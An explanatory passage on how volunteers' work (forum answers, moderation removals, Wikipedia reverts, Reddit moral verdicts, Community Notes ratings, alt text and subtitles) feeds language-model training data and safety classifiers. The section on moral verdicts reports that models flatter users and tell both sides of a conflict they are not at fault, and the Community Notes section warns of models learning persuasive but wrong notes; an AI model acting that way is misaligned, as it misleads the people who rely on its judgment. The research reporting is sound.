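Another of their experiments bears on whether developers still need volunteers' text itself. They took four collections of web pages and replaced a third of each with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the average score on the 22 tests by 1.4 to 2.2 points for the three collections that had not gone through the new filter, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the filtered one. Adding the well-regarded sources directly therefore did harm on average when the filter was good enough. The models had only 1.4 billion parameters, though, and not every developer drew the same conclusion.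 Olmo 2's developers still included Stack Exchange text in its midtraining mix.

The complete filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, selected from a pool of 240 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on it scored 64% on MMLU, about the same as Llama 3 8B, which took more than six times as much computing power to train.

### The filter's later life

Since Li and colleagues released the classifier, other developers have used it or copied its recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses it alongside a second fastText filter, which was trained on AI-written text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes tests of a new classifier built from the same two sources as the original. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists both sources among the examples for its own filter, together with textbooks and other material. Ettinger and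 colleagues added chatbot conversations to the recipe for Olmo 3. By October 2026, the original was one of ten classifiers that *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) used to score entire websites, which could eventually affect what crawlers collect.

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) ran the original classifier on web pages crawled in December 2025. It added a second classifier, trained to recognize text resembling standard benchmark questions, and accepted a page if either one scored it highly enough. This kept 50 billion tokens from the crawl, compared with 40 billion using the DataComp-LM method. Answers that Reddit users wrote years earlier therefore affected which new pages were selected for training.

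Gowtham and colleagues also report the original method's cutoff. The classifier gives each page a probability of belonging with the good examples, and a score of 0.018 is enough for a page to be kept. A page can therefore be in the top 10% even if the classifier gives it a 98% probability of being ordinary web text. Very little of the web looks like a forum answer, and the filter mostly ranks pages that don't.

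### What the filter actually favors

It is natural to suppose that such a filter works by finding pages similar to its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier of this type, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary texts, gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

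where p_good(x) is how probable the page is among the good examples and p_web(x) how probable it is on the ordinary web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose page A has probability 0.002 among the good examples and 0.001 on the web, while page B has 0.010 and 0.020. (Real values would be far smaller, but only the ratio matters.) Page B is five times as typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.33 and page A scores 0.67, because page B is even more typical of the web.

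Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on more and less strictly filtered data. One of their sets of good examples combined OpenHermes with Explain Like I'm Five. Stricter filtering raised scores on a test of school science questions, but past a certain point it made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes mainly from removing poor pages. A filter built partly on the nurse's answer may therefore do more to keep spam out than to bring in pages that explain things the way she does.

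The same ratio helps explain the filter's best-known bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports an experiment that followed the DataComp-LM recipe and examined the texts with extreme scores. Many well-written texts, especially ones resembling news articles, had a 0% probability of being good. One was a clear account of what fashion and cosmetics companies had donated during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many of those scored at 100% were plainly noise.

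The paper's explanation for the first error is that the good examples are mostly questions and answers, with almost no news, while the ordinary web pages include plenty of it, so the classifier may have learned to associate a news style with ordinary pages. For the second error, the paper suggests that OpenHermes contains a lot of mathematics and code, and that a classifier that uses only words and word pairs can't distinguish a formula from a string of meaningless symbols. Both explanations are hypotheses. The paper also promotes a rival method and picked out extreme cases, so it shows that these errors occur but not how common they are.

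Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* that the filter also keeps too little of the web's text about programming, and that models trained on what remains do worse on code than models trained on pages chosen for variety. Li and colleagues had noticed that their models were weak at code and mathematics, but attributed this to the project's focus on language. If Ma and colleagues are right, the filter is part of the cause. A filter built on other volunteers' answers would then be discarding pages about programming, even though programmers are among the most productive volunteers on the web.

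Like question-and-answer filters, filters trained on AI ratings can reward style. FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters learned from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Scores rose for all three filters, and between 5% and 7% of pages that should have failed now passed. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, on a scale from 0 to 5. Replacing volunteers' text with AI ratings changes which style a filter favors, but there is no sign that it removes the bias toward style.

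### Questions, critiques and math problems

Developers who no longer want volunteers' answers may still want their questions, because the range of things people ask is hard to invent. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) draws on 10.6 million queries from Stack Exchange and 7.47 million from Reddit. These made up about four fifths of its material, and most of the rest came from search engines and chatbot logs.

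They used the queries to turn ordinary web pages into training conversations. First, a small language model made each query into a template by replacing its specific parts with blanks. The question the nurse answered might become "Why do people [physical reaction] when they have [illness]?" A search program then matched each web page with templates for questions that the page contained answers to. Another model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be copied from the page. A judge model then discarded the poor results. This process produced about 1.08 billion questions with answers from one large web collection.

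Models with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on such pairs did considerably better than models trained on the original pages. They scored 33.0 on MixEval, a mix of benchmark questions selected to agree with human judgments, compared with 24.0 for the others. This comparison doesn't show what the forum questions contributed, because it also includes the effects of everything else in the process.

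The number of queries collected from each source was also a poor guide to how many were used. About half of the generated questions came from search-engine templates and 27% from Reddit. Stack Exchange, the largest source of queries, supplied at most 1%. Patel and colleagues don't directly explain the difference, but they say that complex templates are hard to match with documents. They also chose templates to resemble the complexity of real chatbot requests. A typical Stack Exchange question is full of version numbers and error messages, so it probably fits few web pages other than its own.

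Questions count as volunteer data only in a loose sense, because asking is less like prosocial work than answering is. Someone who asks why a fever causes shivering wants to know, and may not be thinking of anyone else. Some questions do help later readers, though, and people on Stack Exchange put real effort into making theirs clear.

Critiques are a better fit. Forum users often reply to an answer by pointing out an error or a missing step. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a project at Meta, collected such replies from Stack Exchange and Reddit as examples of useful criticism and used them, along with feedback from paid annotators, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to criticize other models' answers. The forum commenters wrote their criticism for the person who answered, or for readers who might otherwise have been misled.

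In mathematics, forums supply both problems and a way of checking solutions. Art of Problem Solving is a website where students and teachers discuss competition problems. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA gathered 540,000 problems from its forums and had AI models write 3.2 million long solutions. Another model extracted the correct answers from the forum discussions, and when it found none, the researchers used the answer the AI models gave most often. A user's carefully explained solution therefore served as an answer key, while the model trained on this data learned its reasoning from other models.

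A newer NVIDIA dataset, *Nemotron-Math* (2025), relies more on Stack Exchange, with 262,000 problems from there and 85,000 from Art of Problem Solving. An open OpenAI model generated the dataset's 7.5 million solutions, more than 20 for each problem a person posted.

Volunteers' questions can also help train a model by serving as negative examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning, compared several filters for choosing programming questions. One used questions from Code Golf, a Stack Exchange site where people compete to write the shortest program, as examples of what to keep. Others used questions from Code Review, where people ask for comments on working code, as examples of what to leave out.

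### OpenAssistant

The people in all of these cases were writing for other people, whereas OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write for a chatbot. LAION, a German nonprofit known for its open image datasets, started the project soon after ChatGPT appeared, hoping to build an open alternative. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues reported in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) that more than 13,500 volunteers had produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

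On the project's website, volunteers could write requests as the user or replies as the assistant. Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation became a tree with alternative replies at every branch. This produced both demonstrations and preference data.

Volunteers also rated one another's messages for quality and flagged spam and offensive content, producing 461,292 ratings in all. They ranked alternative replies from best to worst, and the site combined the rankings of several people. Moderators dealt with problem messages. Just over 10,000 trees completed the whole process.

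The contributors were far from representative of chatbot users. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 201 were men, and the median age was 26. English and Spanish together made up about 70% of the messages. Stack Exchange and Reddit have similar biases, but their forums also attract people with other interests, such as cooking or gardening, while a project to build a chatbot attracts people interested in chatbots.

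OpenAssistant stopped collecting data in late 2023, and its final release contained nearly 14,000 completed trees. The data was more successful than the chatbot. In *QLoRA* (2023), for example, Dettmers and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 of the top-ranked conversations to train Guanaco, which was for a time one of the strongest open chatbots. Since then, developers have increasingly used the requests without the replies, as Olmo 3's developers did. FineInstructions uses only 3,920 OpenAssistant requests, compared with 18 million forum queries, but they are also among the real chatbot requests it uses as examples to set the complexity of its questions.

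### Aya

Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, organized Aya to do for many languages what OpenAssistant had done mainly for English and Spanish. According to *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), 2,997 people from 119 countries contributed about 204,000 prompts and responses in 65 languages. They wrote about 139,000 of these from scratch and made the rest by correcting existing examples, many of them machine translations.

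Contributors had to be fluent in the language they worked in, and regional coordinators recruited speakers of languages that AI datasets usually neglect. As in OpenAssistant, volunteers checked one another's work. They rated other people's examples and could edit a response that was wrong or unnatural. The site ranked contributors on a leaderboard that rewarded reviewing and editing as well as writing.

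For smaller languages, this system depended on very few people. The median language had 15 annotators, and Sindhi, which tens of millions of people speak, had one active annotator. One person's vocabulary and opinions could become the model's main example of how a helpful assistant speaks that language, with nobody else to correct their mistakes.

The volunteers' examples were also only a small part of what the project released. A companion collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, mostly from existing datasets that the organizers converted into instructions or machine-translated. Cohere For AI used both to train Aya 101, an open model covering 101 languages, in February 2024. Two later models from that year, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, cover only 23 languages, and Expanse was trained largely on responses written by other AI models.

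## Moderation decisions and moral verdicts as safety labels

Volunteers who moderate Reddit, patrol Wikipedia or run Facebook groups review what other people post, remove what breaks the rules and sometimes explain why. Each decision can serve as a training example for a safety classifier.

### What a moderator's action records

HigherStudyAbroad, a private Facebook group for Bangladeshi students who want to study abroad, had about 226,900 members and 30 volunteers in August 2026. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the volunteers review posts and membership requests, check information about visas and scholarships, and screen out scams. At AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for questions about history, moderators also judge whether an answer is thorough enough and, since ChatGPT appeared, whether a person wrote it. Gilbert, one of the forum's moderators,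 describes this work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026).

A moderation label records that a person judged a piece of content acceptable or not under a community's rules. How much of that judgment is preserved depends on the website. Suppose someone replies to the nurse's explanation of shivering with "just buy a coat", and a moderator removes the joke and posts a note citing rule 3. A researcher with an archived copy of the joke then has the text, the conversation and the broken rule. If the moderator leaves no note, the researcher learns only that the comment disappeared. A user's report is weaker evidence because the moderator may disagree with it. Outsiders never see most moderation decisions in a private group like HigherStudyAbroad.

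Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles public, so a program can find rejected edits without an explanation from the editor. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from French Wikipedia, counts a new version of an article as a revert if it is identical to one of the previous 15. The revert undid the edits in between.

### From Reddit removals to a rule-violation detector

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, turned removals into training data in five steps:

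1. They collected the 500 most recent comments by each moderator of the 100,000 most popular Reddit forums.
2. They kept replies to removed comments that cited a rule by number or quoted it.
3. They looked up the removed comments in Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. They recovered about 20,000, but another 21,000 were missing.
4. They added about 32,000 comments from the same discussions that moderators had left alone.
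5. They sorted the broken rules into nine types, such as harassment, spam and wrong format, and trained a model to detect each type.

The data covers 3,234 forums. The best version of the detector reached an average F1 score of 78.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector did considerably better when the researchers simply put the forum's name in front of each comment.

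Only 55% of the removed comments had broken rules against incivility or hate speech. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, missed 42% of all violations. Much of a moderator's work has nothing to do with toxicity, and Perspective was never meant to spot violations such as a missing tag or an off-topic post.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a model must name the exact rule a comment breaks, if any. The researchers matched 9 million moderator comments to forum rules by similarity of meaning, then filtered the matches to 13,371 violations from 1,989 forums. Each violation comes with an acceptable comment from the same discussion. The researchers checked 100 of the moderators' comments by hand and found that the automatic matching had picked the right rule for 96.

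OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, scored 57.6%, while a model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. That comparison understates GPT-5.2's performance, because it named the right rule for 43% of the violations, and guessing among the usual eight or nine options would succeed only about 12% of the time. But it also wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable comments, which would make it a poor moderator. It did best on rules found almost everywhere, with 69% accuracy on civility and 63% on self-promotion. Its accuracy was below 50% on rules about relevance and low effort.

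Past moderation decisions seem to contain information that the written rules lack. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) makes this argument about Reddit, where forums with nearly identical rules remove different things. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that one model judged comments more accurately when it was given earlier moderator decisions, and that the gain was larger in communities with many recorded decisions. *Asking For It* (2025) describes detectors trained on Reddit data and on the public moderation logs of Lemmy, a network of independent forums. The detectors take a community's full list of rules as input, and they worked well on communities and rules that were not in their training data.

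### Wikipedia edits, labeled by hand and by revert

Wikipedia volunteers have labeled edits specifically to train a service that scores them so that patrollers know which to check first. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes how volunteers looked at samples of edits and recorded whether each was damaging and whether the editor had acted in good faith. The form hid the editor's identity to reduce prejudice. Volunteers recorded good faith separately because patrollers wanted to treat a newcomer's honest mistake differently from vandalism. A chatbot that refuses requests could use this distinction, but few safety datasets make it.

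The English model's published statistics cover 19,445 edits, of which 743 were damaging. At its standard setting, the model caught 55% of the damaging edits, and about a third of the edits it flagged were damaging. At a more sensitive setting, though, patrollers could find 75% of the damaging edits by checking only 12% of all edits. Checking every edit to every language edition would take 483 hours a day, even at ten edits a minute.

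Volunteers also found errors that the engineers would probably have missed. The model treated "ha" as a sign of joking vandalism, but in Italian it means "has". Italian editors sorted the model's false alarms by theme, and the engineers took the word off the list.

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) used reverts as labels because labeling by hand is slow. Its dataset has 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from six months of 2022, about 8% of them reverted. The model trained on it ranked a random reverted edit above a random surviving one 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES. The Wikimedia Foundation has since planned to use a multilingual revert model in Automoderator, which undoes edits without human review. In a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where its developers track their work, the estimated share of mistaken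 reverts is about 1% at the setting under discussion.

A revert is a less reliable label than a volunteer's considered answer. Editors often undo bad edits, but *StRE* (2019) points out that they also undo some good ones. In an edit war, where two sides keep undoing each other's changes, about half of the reverted edits may be attempts to repair the article. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore dropped reverts that the next editor undid.

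Bias against anonymous editors was harder to remove. Editors reverted anonymous contributions about eight times as often as those of registered users. ORES flagged anonymous contributions 20 times as often, and the new model 9.5 times. The new model's most influential input was whether an editor was anonymous. A model trained on past decisions can thus be biased against a group of people, even more strongly than the people who made the decisions.

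These classifiers mostly serve Wikipedia itself, but reverts and other edits have also helped train language models. Askell and colleagues used Wikipedia edits for preference-model pretraining, with the vandalized text as the worse member of each pair. Pretraining on these edits alone, without any forum votes, made their largest model learn faster from small sets of purpose-made comparisons. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on a collection of 172,692 human edits from Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers. Edits that made a sentence more fluent served as good examples for a classifier, and the same edits in reverse served as bad ones. The classifier helped score a language model's attempts to rewrite inappropriate arguments, but over half of its examples came from Google's Gemini. *WETBench* (2025) identified 2.3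 million revisions related to neutrality on English Wikipedia alone, so many more edits are available.

### Volunteers' words, paid workers' labels

The best-known safety data from Wikipedia was labeled by paid workers. For *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon paid crowd workers to mark personal attacks in more than 100,000 comments from the talk pages where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw, a Google unit, later released a similar dataset of toxic comments. Volunteers wrote the comments in both datasets, but insulting someone on a talk page is not prosocial labor. The Allen Institute for AI trained filters on the Jigsaw data to remove hateful and sexual text from Dolma, the pretraining collection for its first OLMo models.

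Developers of open safety models also report using paid or automated labeling. Meta trained Llama Guard (2023) on about 14,000 prompts and responses labeled by its own red team, a group that deliberately looks for ways to make a model misbehave. The Allen Institute relied mainly on GPT-4 to write and label the training examples for WildGuard (2024), and Alibaba used its own Qwen models to label data for Qwen3Guard (2025). None of the three developers lists moderators' removals as a source. One likely reason is that these models screen conversations with chatbots, and few forum comments resemble a request for help making a weapon. Companies also want a classifier to enforce their own policy. Commercial developers may use the data they buy from Reddit differently, but they publish too little to tell.

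Moderators therefore seem to contribute little directly to safety classifiers. They probably affect chatbots more by deleting spam and abuse that would otherwise end up in pretraining text and voting data.

### Moral verdicts from Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and ask strangers who was wrong. Commenters give one of five verdicts: the writer was wrong, the other person was wrong, everyone was wrong, no one was wrong, or there isn't enough information to judge. These verdicts are volunteer data about right and wrong in everyday life, a subject most content rules don't address.

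Researchers have handled disagreement among the judges in opposite ways. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected 625,000 judgments on 32,000 stories and kept the whole distribution of verdicts for each story, so a model can learn that a case divides people. ETHICS (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) included longer stories from the forum only when at least 95% of voters agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but limits these stories to easy cases. Askell and colleagues tested their vote-trained models on the five sets of ethical judgments from ETHICS.

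The Commonsense Norm Bank (2021) is much larger, with 1.7 million moral judgments gathered to train Delphi, a model that answered ethical questions. It includes parts of both datasets. Crowd workers made most of its judgments, often about situations that Reddit users had described, so the collection as a whole should not be counted as volunteer data.

More recently, researchers have used the verdicts to test chatbots for flattery. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave language models posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, along with ordinary requests for advice. On average, the models protected the writer's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each side, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of cases. The second result is more convincing because a model that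 sides with whoever is asking is inconsistent even if the forum's verdict is wrong.

The verdicts have weaknesses as moral data. Commenters hear only one side, can see what others have already decided, and judge only the conflicts that people choose to post.

### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system, called Community Notes, tries to find notes that people with different views rate as helpful. Its basic formula is:

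predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_rater reflects how generous a rater is. The two f values are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, i_note, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X normally shows a note if i_note reaches about 0.40.

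Suppose nine raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has −1, and μ and i_rater add up to 0.3 for all of them. Note A has an i_note of 0.42 and an f_note of 0, so everyone's predicted rating is 0.72. Note B has an i_note of 0.10 and an f_note of 0.4, so the predicted rating is 0.8 for the nine raters and 0 for the tenth. Both notes average 0.72, but only note A would appear. A preference model trained on simple vote totals would treat them as equally good.

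In July 2025 X began letting developers connect AI systems that write Community Notes. Volunteers still rate the notes, and AI-written notes have to meet the same standard as any others. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), co-written by members of the Community Notes team, proposes also training the AI writers on these ratings, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper warns that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, and that the volume of AI notes could overwhelm the raters. Unlike forum voters, these volunteers can at least know that their ratings help to judge AI writing.

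### Local rules, missing reasons and unrepresentative judges

A removal shows that a comment was unwelcome in one place, which is often a poor guide to whether it was harmful. Gilbert explains that AskHistorians removes jokes, bare links and short answers to make room for expert answers, which take longer to write. A safety model trained on those removals would learn to treat short answers as misconduct. *The Internet’s Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes norms that hold across most of Reddit from those of a few forums or just one. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) suggests a way to separate them using 100 classifiers, each trained on the removals of a single forum. If most of the classifiers would remove a comment, it is probably unacceptable almost anywhere.

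Missing reasons are harder to repair. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 forums, mostly political, that had chosen to make them public. Only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments came with a usable reason. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had acted on the entire discussion, so the comments themselves may have been harmless. Bots took 44% of the actions, often by matching keywords. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic looked for the letters "tren".

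Moderators, including bots, disagreed in about one case in seven. In 87% of these disagreements, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore what the bot had removed. A developer who trains on first decisions would therefore partly be copying a keyword filter. Training on final decisions is better, but the best language model in the study did little better than chance on comments that human moderators disagreed about.

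The data from Kachwala and colleagues has the opposite gap. It includes only violations that a moderator explained in public, and moderators often remove the worst posts without explaining why. The most serious cases, which matter most for safety, are therefore probably underrepresented.

The moderators are also few and unrepresentative. The 24 forums had 783 human moderators over five years, and all 17 volunteers Taposhi and colleagues interviewed were men. Moderators are self-selected, and on many forums existing moderators choose new ones, so their standards can differ even from those of their forum's members.

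Defenders of volunteer labels can reply that the alternative is even narrower. The data from Park and colleagues draws on nearly 25,000 rules and 30,000 moderators, whereas the first Llama Guard had six categories of harm, chosen by one company. But the number of rules exaggerates their variety. *Federating Governance* (2026) examined 1,100 rules from Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and found that 85% fitted an existing list of rule types. Communities differ more in how they apply a rule than in what it is about, and a dataset preserves that difference only if it records which community made each decision. If a developer merges all the removals under a single label such as "harmful", differences between communities look like random inconsistencies in the labels.

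## Subtitles, transcripts and image descriptions

People who describe photographs for blind readers or subtitle videos for deaf viewers pair words with images or sound, whereas answers, votes and moderators' decisions all concern text. Developers needed enormous numbers of these pairs to build models that process images and audio, and accessibility work had already put many of them on the web.

Nearly all of this is perception data, from which a model learns what a picture shows or what someone said, not how to treat the person asking. It becomes relevant to alignment mainly later, when developers teach instruction-following to models that process images and audio.

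### From alt text to image-text pairs

Alt text is a description attached to an image on a web page so that a screen reader can read it aloud. Google researchers used it to build Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images with captions. According to *Conceptual 12M* (2021), their software dropped images of the wrong size or with offensive content, and text that didn't read like a caption. It kept a pair only if the text overlapped with labels that an image recognition program gave the picture. It then deleted dates and replaced names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" both became "actor".

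*Vision Language Transformers* (2023) reproduces an alt text that named Justin Timberlake, the festival, the date and the town. The finished caption was "pop artist performs at the festival in a city", which leaves out details a blind fan would have wanted. Captions like this were still good enough for training. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) reports that 90.3% of a sample of 4,000 captions were rated good by at least two out of three raters.

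OpenAI used a much larger dataset for CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text fits an image. It collected about 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that matched roughly 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI never released the dataset.

CLIP learns by contrastive training, which means telling true pairs from false ones. The model turns each image and each text into a list of numbers and computes a similarity, s, for every combination in a batch. The probability it gives to text j as the partner of image i is:

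P(text j for image i) = e^(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k e^(s_ik / τ)

The sum covers all the texts in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 with its own alt text and 0.20 and 0.10 with two others, and τ is 0.1. The model then gives the right text a 67% chance. Training raises the similarity of the true pair and lowers the others, so whoever wrote the alt text has in effect supplied the correct answer. Training also matches each text to the images in the same way. With only two texts, this is the formula that preference models use for two answers, apart from τ.

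LAION, the nonprofit that later organized OpenAssistant, built a public counterpart. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), its software searched Common Crawl for images with alt text and discarded very short texts and very small files. It then used CLIP to score how closely each remaining image matched its text, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), and left 5.85 billion. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child abuse images in it, and later released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. Vision models are still pretrained partly on alt text, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes.

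A CLIP score is higher when the text says what the picture looks like. A caption such as "Our street the day before the flood" may tell a blind reader exactly what matters and still score too low to pass a filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined what such a filter did to another collection, of 12.8 billion pairs. The filter was more likely to exclude material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. It kept images from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites at much higher rates than average. People usually write captions for such sites as part of their work, so the filter probably reduces volunteers' share of the data.

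### From subtitles to speech recognition

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web. Of these, 117,000 hours were in languages other than English, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text. They cut the recordings into 30-second pieces and trained the model to produce the matching text for each.

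The OpenAI team wanted human transcripts, but older speech recognition programs had produced many of the transcripts online. So the team removed any written entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase, and looked for other signs of machine transcription, such as a lack of any commas.

*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such cleaning matters for an open counterpart to Whisper. A small model trained on 2 million hours of English had an average word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 37.2% on 14 tests. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, a typical machine fault, lowered it to 22.7%. Keeping only uploaded transcripts that roughly agreed with a machine's version lowered it to 20.7%, with less than half the data. Subtitles that carefully match the speech are therefore worth more to a developer than a larger amount of careless text.

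Later developers combined human and machine transcripts. *Moonshine* (2024) treats human captions as correct and uses Whisper to label other recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) lists several models and datasets made with Whisper's output, including NVIDIA's Granary. Subtitles that someone wrote for deaf viewers can therefore influence a model whose developer never collected them.

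### From perception to alignment

A chatbot that accepts images usually combines a language model with a component trained on image-text pairs. Developers then fine-tune the combined model on questions and answers about pictures, and most of the original captions are no longer used at that stage. *LiveCC* (2025), which trains a model to comment on video as it plays, follows a similar pattern with speech. It used YouTube's captions for pretraining but not for fine-tuning, because they lacked punctuation and often contained garbled characters. For fine-tuning, it used a version of Whisper to transcribe the speech again.

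Good alt text fits the wide sense of alignment data, because it shows one person trying to inform another. Descriptions of people come closest to the narrow sense, because the writer has to decide what is relevant and respectful to mention. When Facebook introduced automatic alt text in 2016, it made these decisions centrally. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company started with 200 common concepts and removed 103, including gender and vague words such as "young". The software needed a confidence score of about 80% to name a concept, and 98% for a few sensitive ones.

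Volunteers settle the same questions by discussion. Edwards (2023), in *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice*, studied the People's Description Discord Server, where people help one another describe images on Tumblr. An artist there drafted a description of a character with "pure white skin". Others disliked the association of white with purity, one of them suggested "paper white", and the artist agreed. The exchange includes the reasons for the better description, which alignment data often lacks. A program that collects alt text would get at most the final wording.

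### How much of it is altruistic

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of alt text people write to help blind readers. Website owners also write it to rank higher in search engines, as Hong and colleagues point out, and the law requires many public bodies to provide it. The share of images that have alt text gives a rough indication of who writes most of it. In the studies Edwards reviews, estimates of that share run as high as 83%, with popular and government websites often doing well, but as low as 0.1% on Twitter, where ordinary users post the pictures. If that pattern is typical, most alt text comes from organizations with staff and legal duties, and very little from individuals who write it as a kindness.

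The volunteers in Edwards's study describe strangers' posts without pay, and many are disabled themselves. They prefer to put descriptions in the post, where everyone can see them, rather than in the hidden alt text field. LAION's software read only that field, so it would have missed much of the most clearly altruistic work.

Speech data is easier to sort, because some collections are almost entirely volunteers' work. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings, and LibriVox volunteers record free audiobooks. The sizes in the table, except Whisper's, come from *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a collection of speech from YouTube.

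| Collection | Hours | Volunteers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 33,000 | Nearly all |
| Libri-Light, made from LibriVox recordings | 60,000 | Nearly all, but without transcripts |
| YODAS v3, human-made subtitles only | about 40,000 | Unknown |
| Whisper's original training data | 680,000 | Unknown |

Common Voice and LibriVox volunteers mostly contribute their voices. Other volunteers write subtitles on sites such as Amara, where anyone can caption a video, or translate talks for TED. No one has published a count of how much of their text any major model has learned from, and outsiders can't make one for Whisper because OpenAI has not released its training data.

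Human-made subtitles are often paid work, too. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) relies on broadcasters' professional subtitles, which turn dialect into Standard German and shorten what people said. YouTube channel owners may write captions themselves to reach a larger audience, or pay someone else to write them.

### The Amara credit in Whisper

When audio contains no speech, Whisper sometimes transcribes it as "subtitles by the amara org community". This error is the clearest trace of subtitle volunteers in a model's output.

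*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study used 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, noise and silence, and relied on existing labels to exclude speech, singing and all music, so the right transcript for every clip was blank. The version tested, large-v3, wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs, "thanks for watching" a tenth, and the Amara credit 0.46%, or roughly 560 clips. The model also produced "transcript emily beynon", apparently another transcriber's credit.

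Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts. Subtitlers often put a credit at the end of a video, when nobody is speaking, and Radford and colleagues kept some segments without speech in the training data. The model therefore probably learned to predict a credit when speech stops. Coincidence is very unlikely, because a simple language model built from Wikipedia gives the Amara phrase an extremely low probability.

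This is good evidence that Whisper learned from Amara subtitles, but weak evidence of how many it learned from. A credit that appears in the same words at the end of thousands of videos is easier to memorize than the varied sentences before it, so the 0.46% can't serve as an estimate of Amara's share of the training data.

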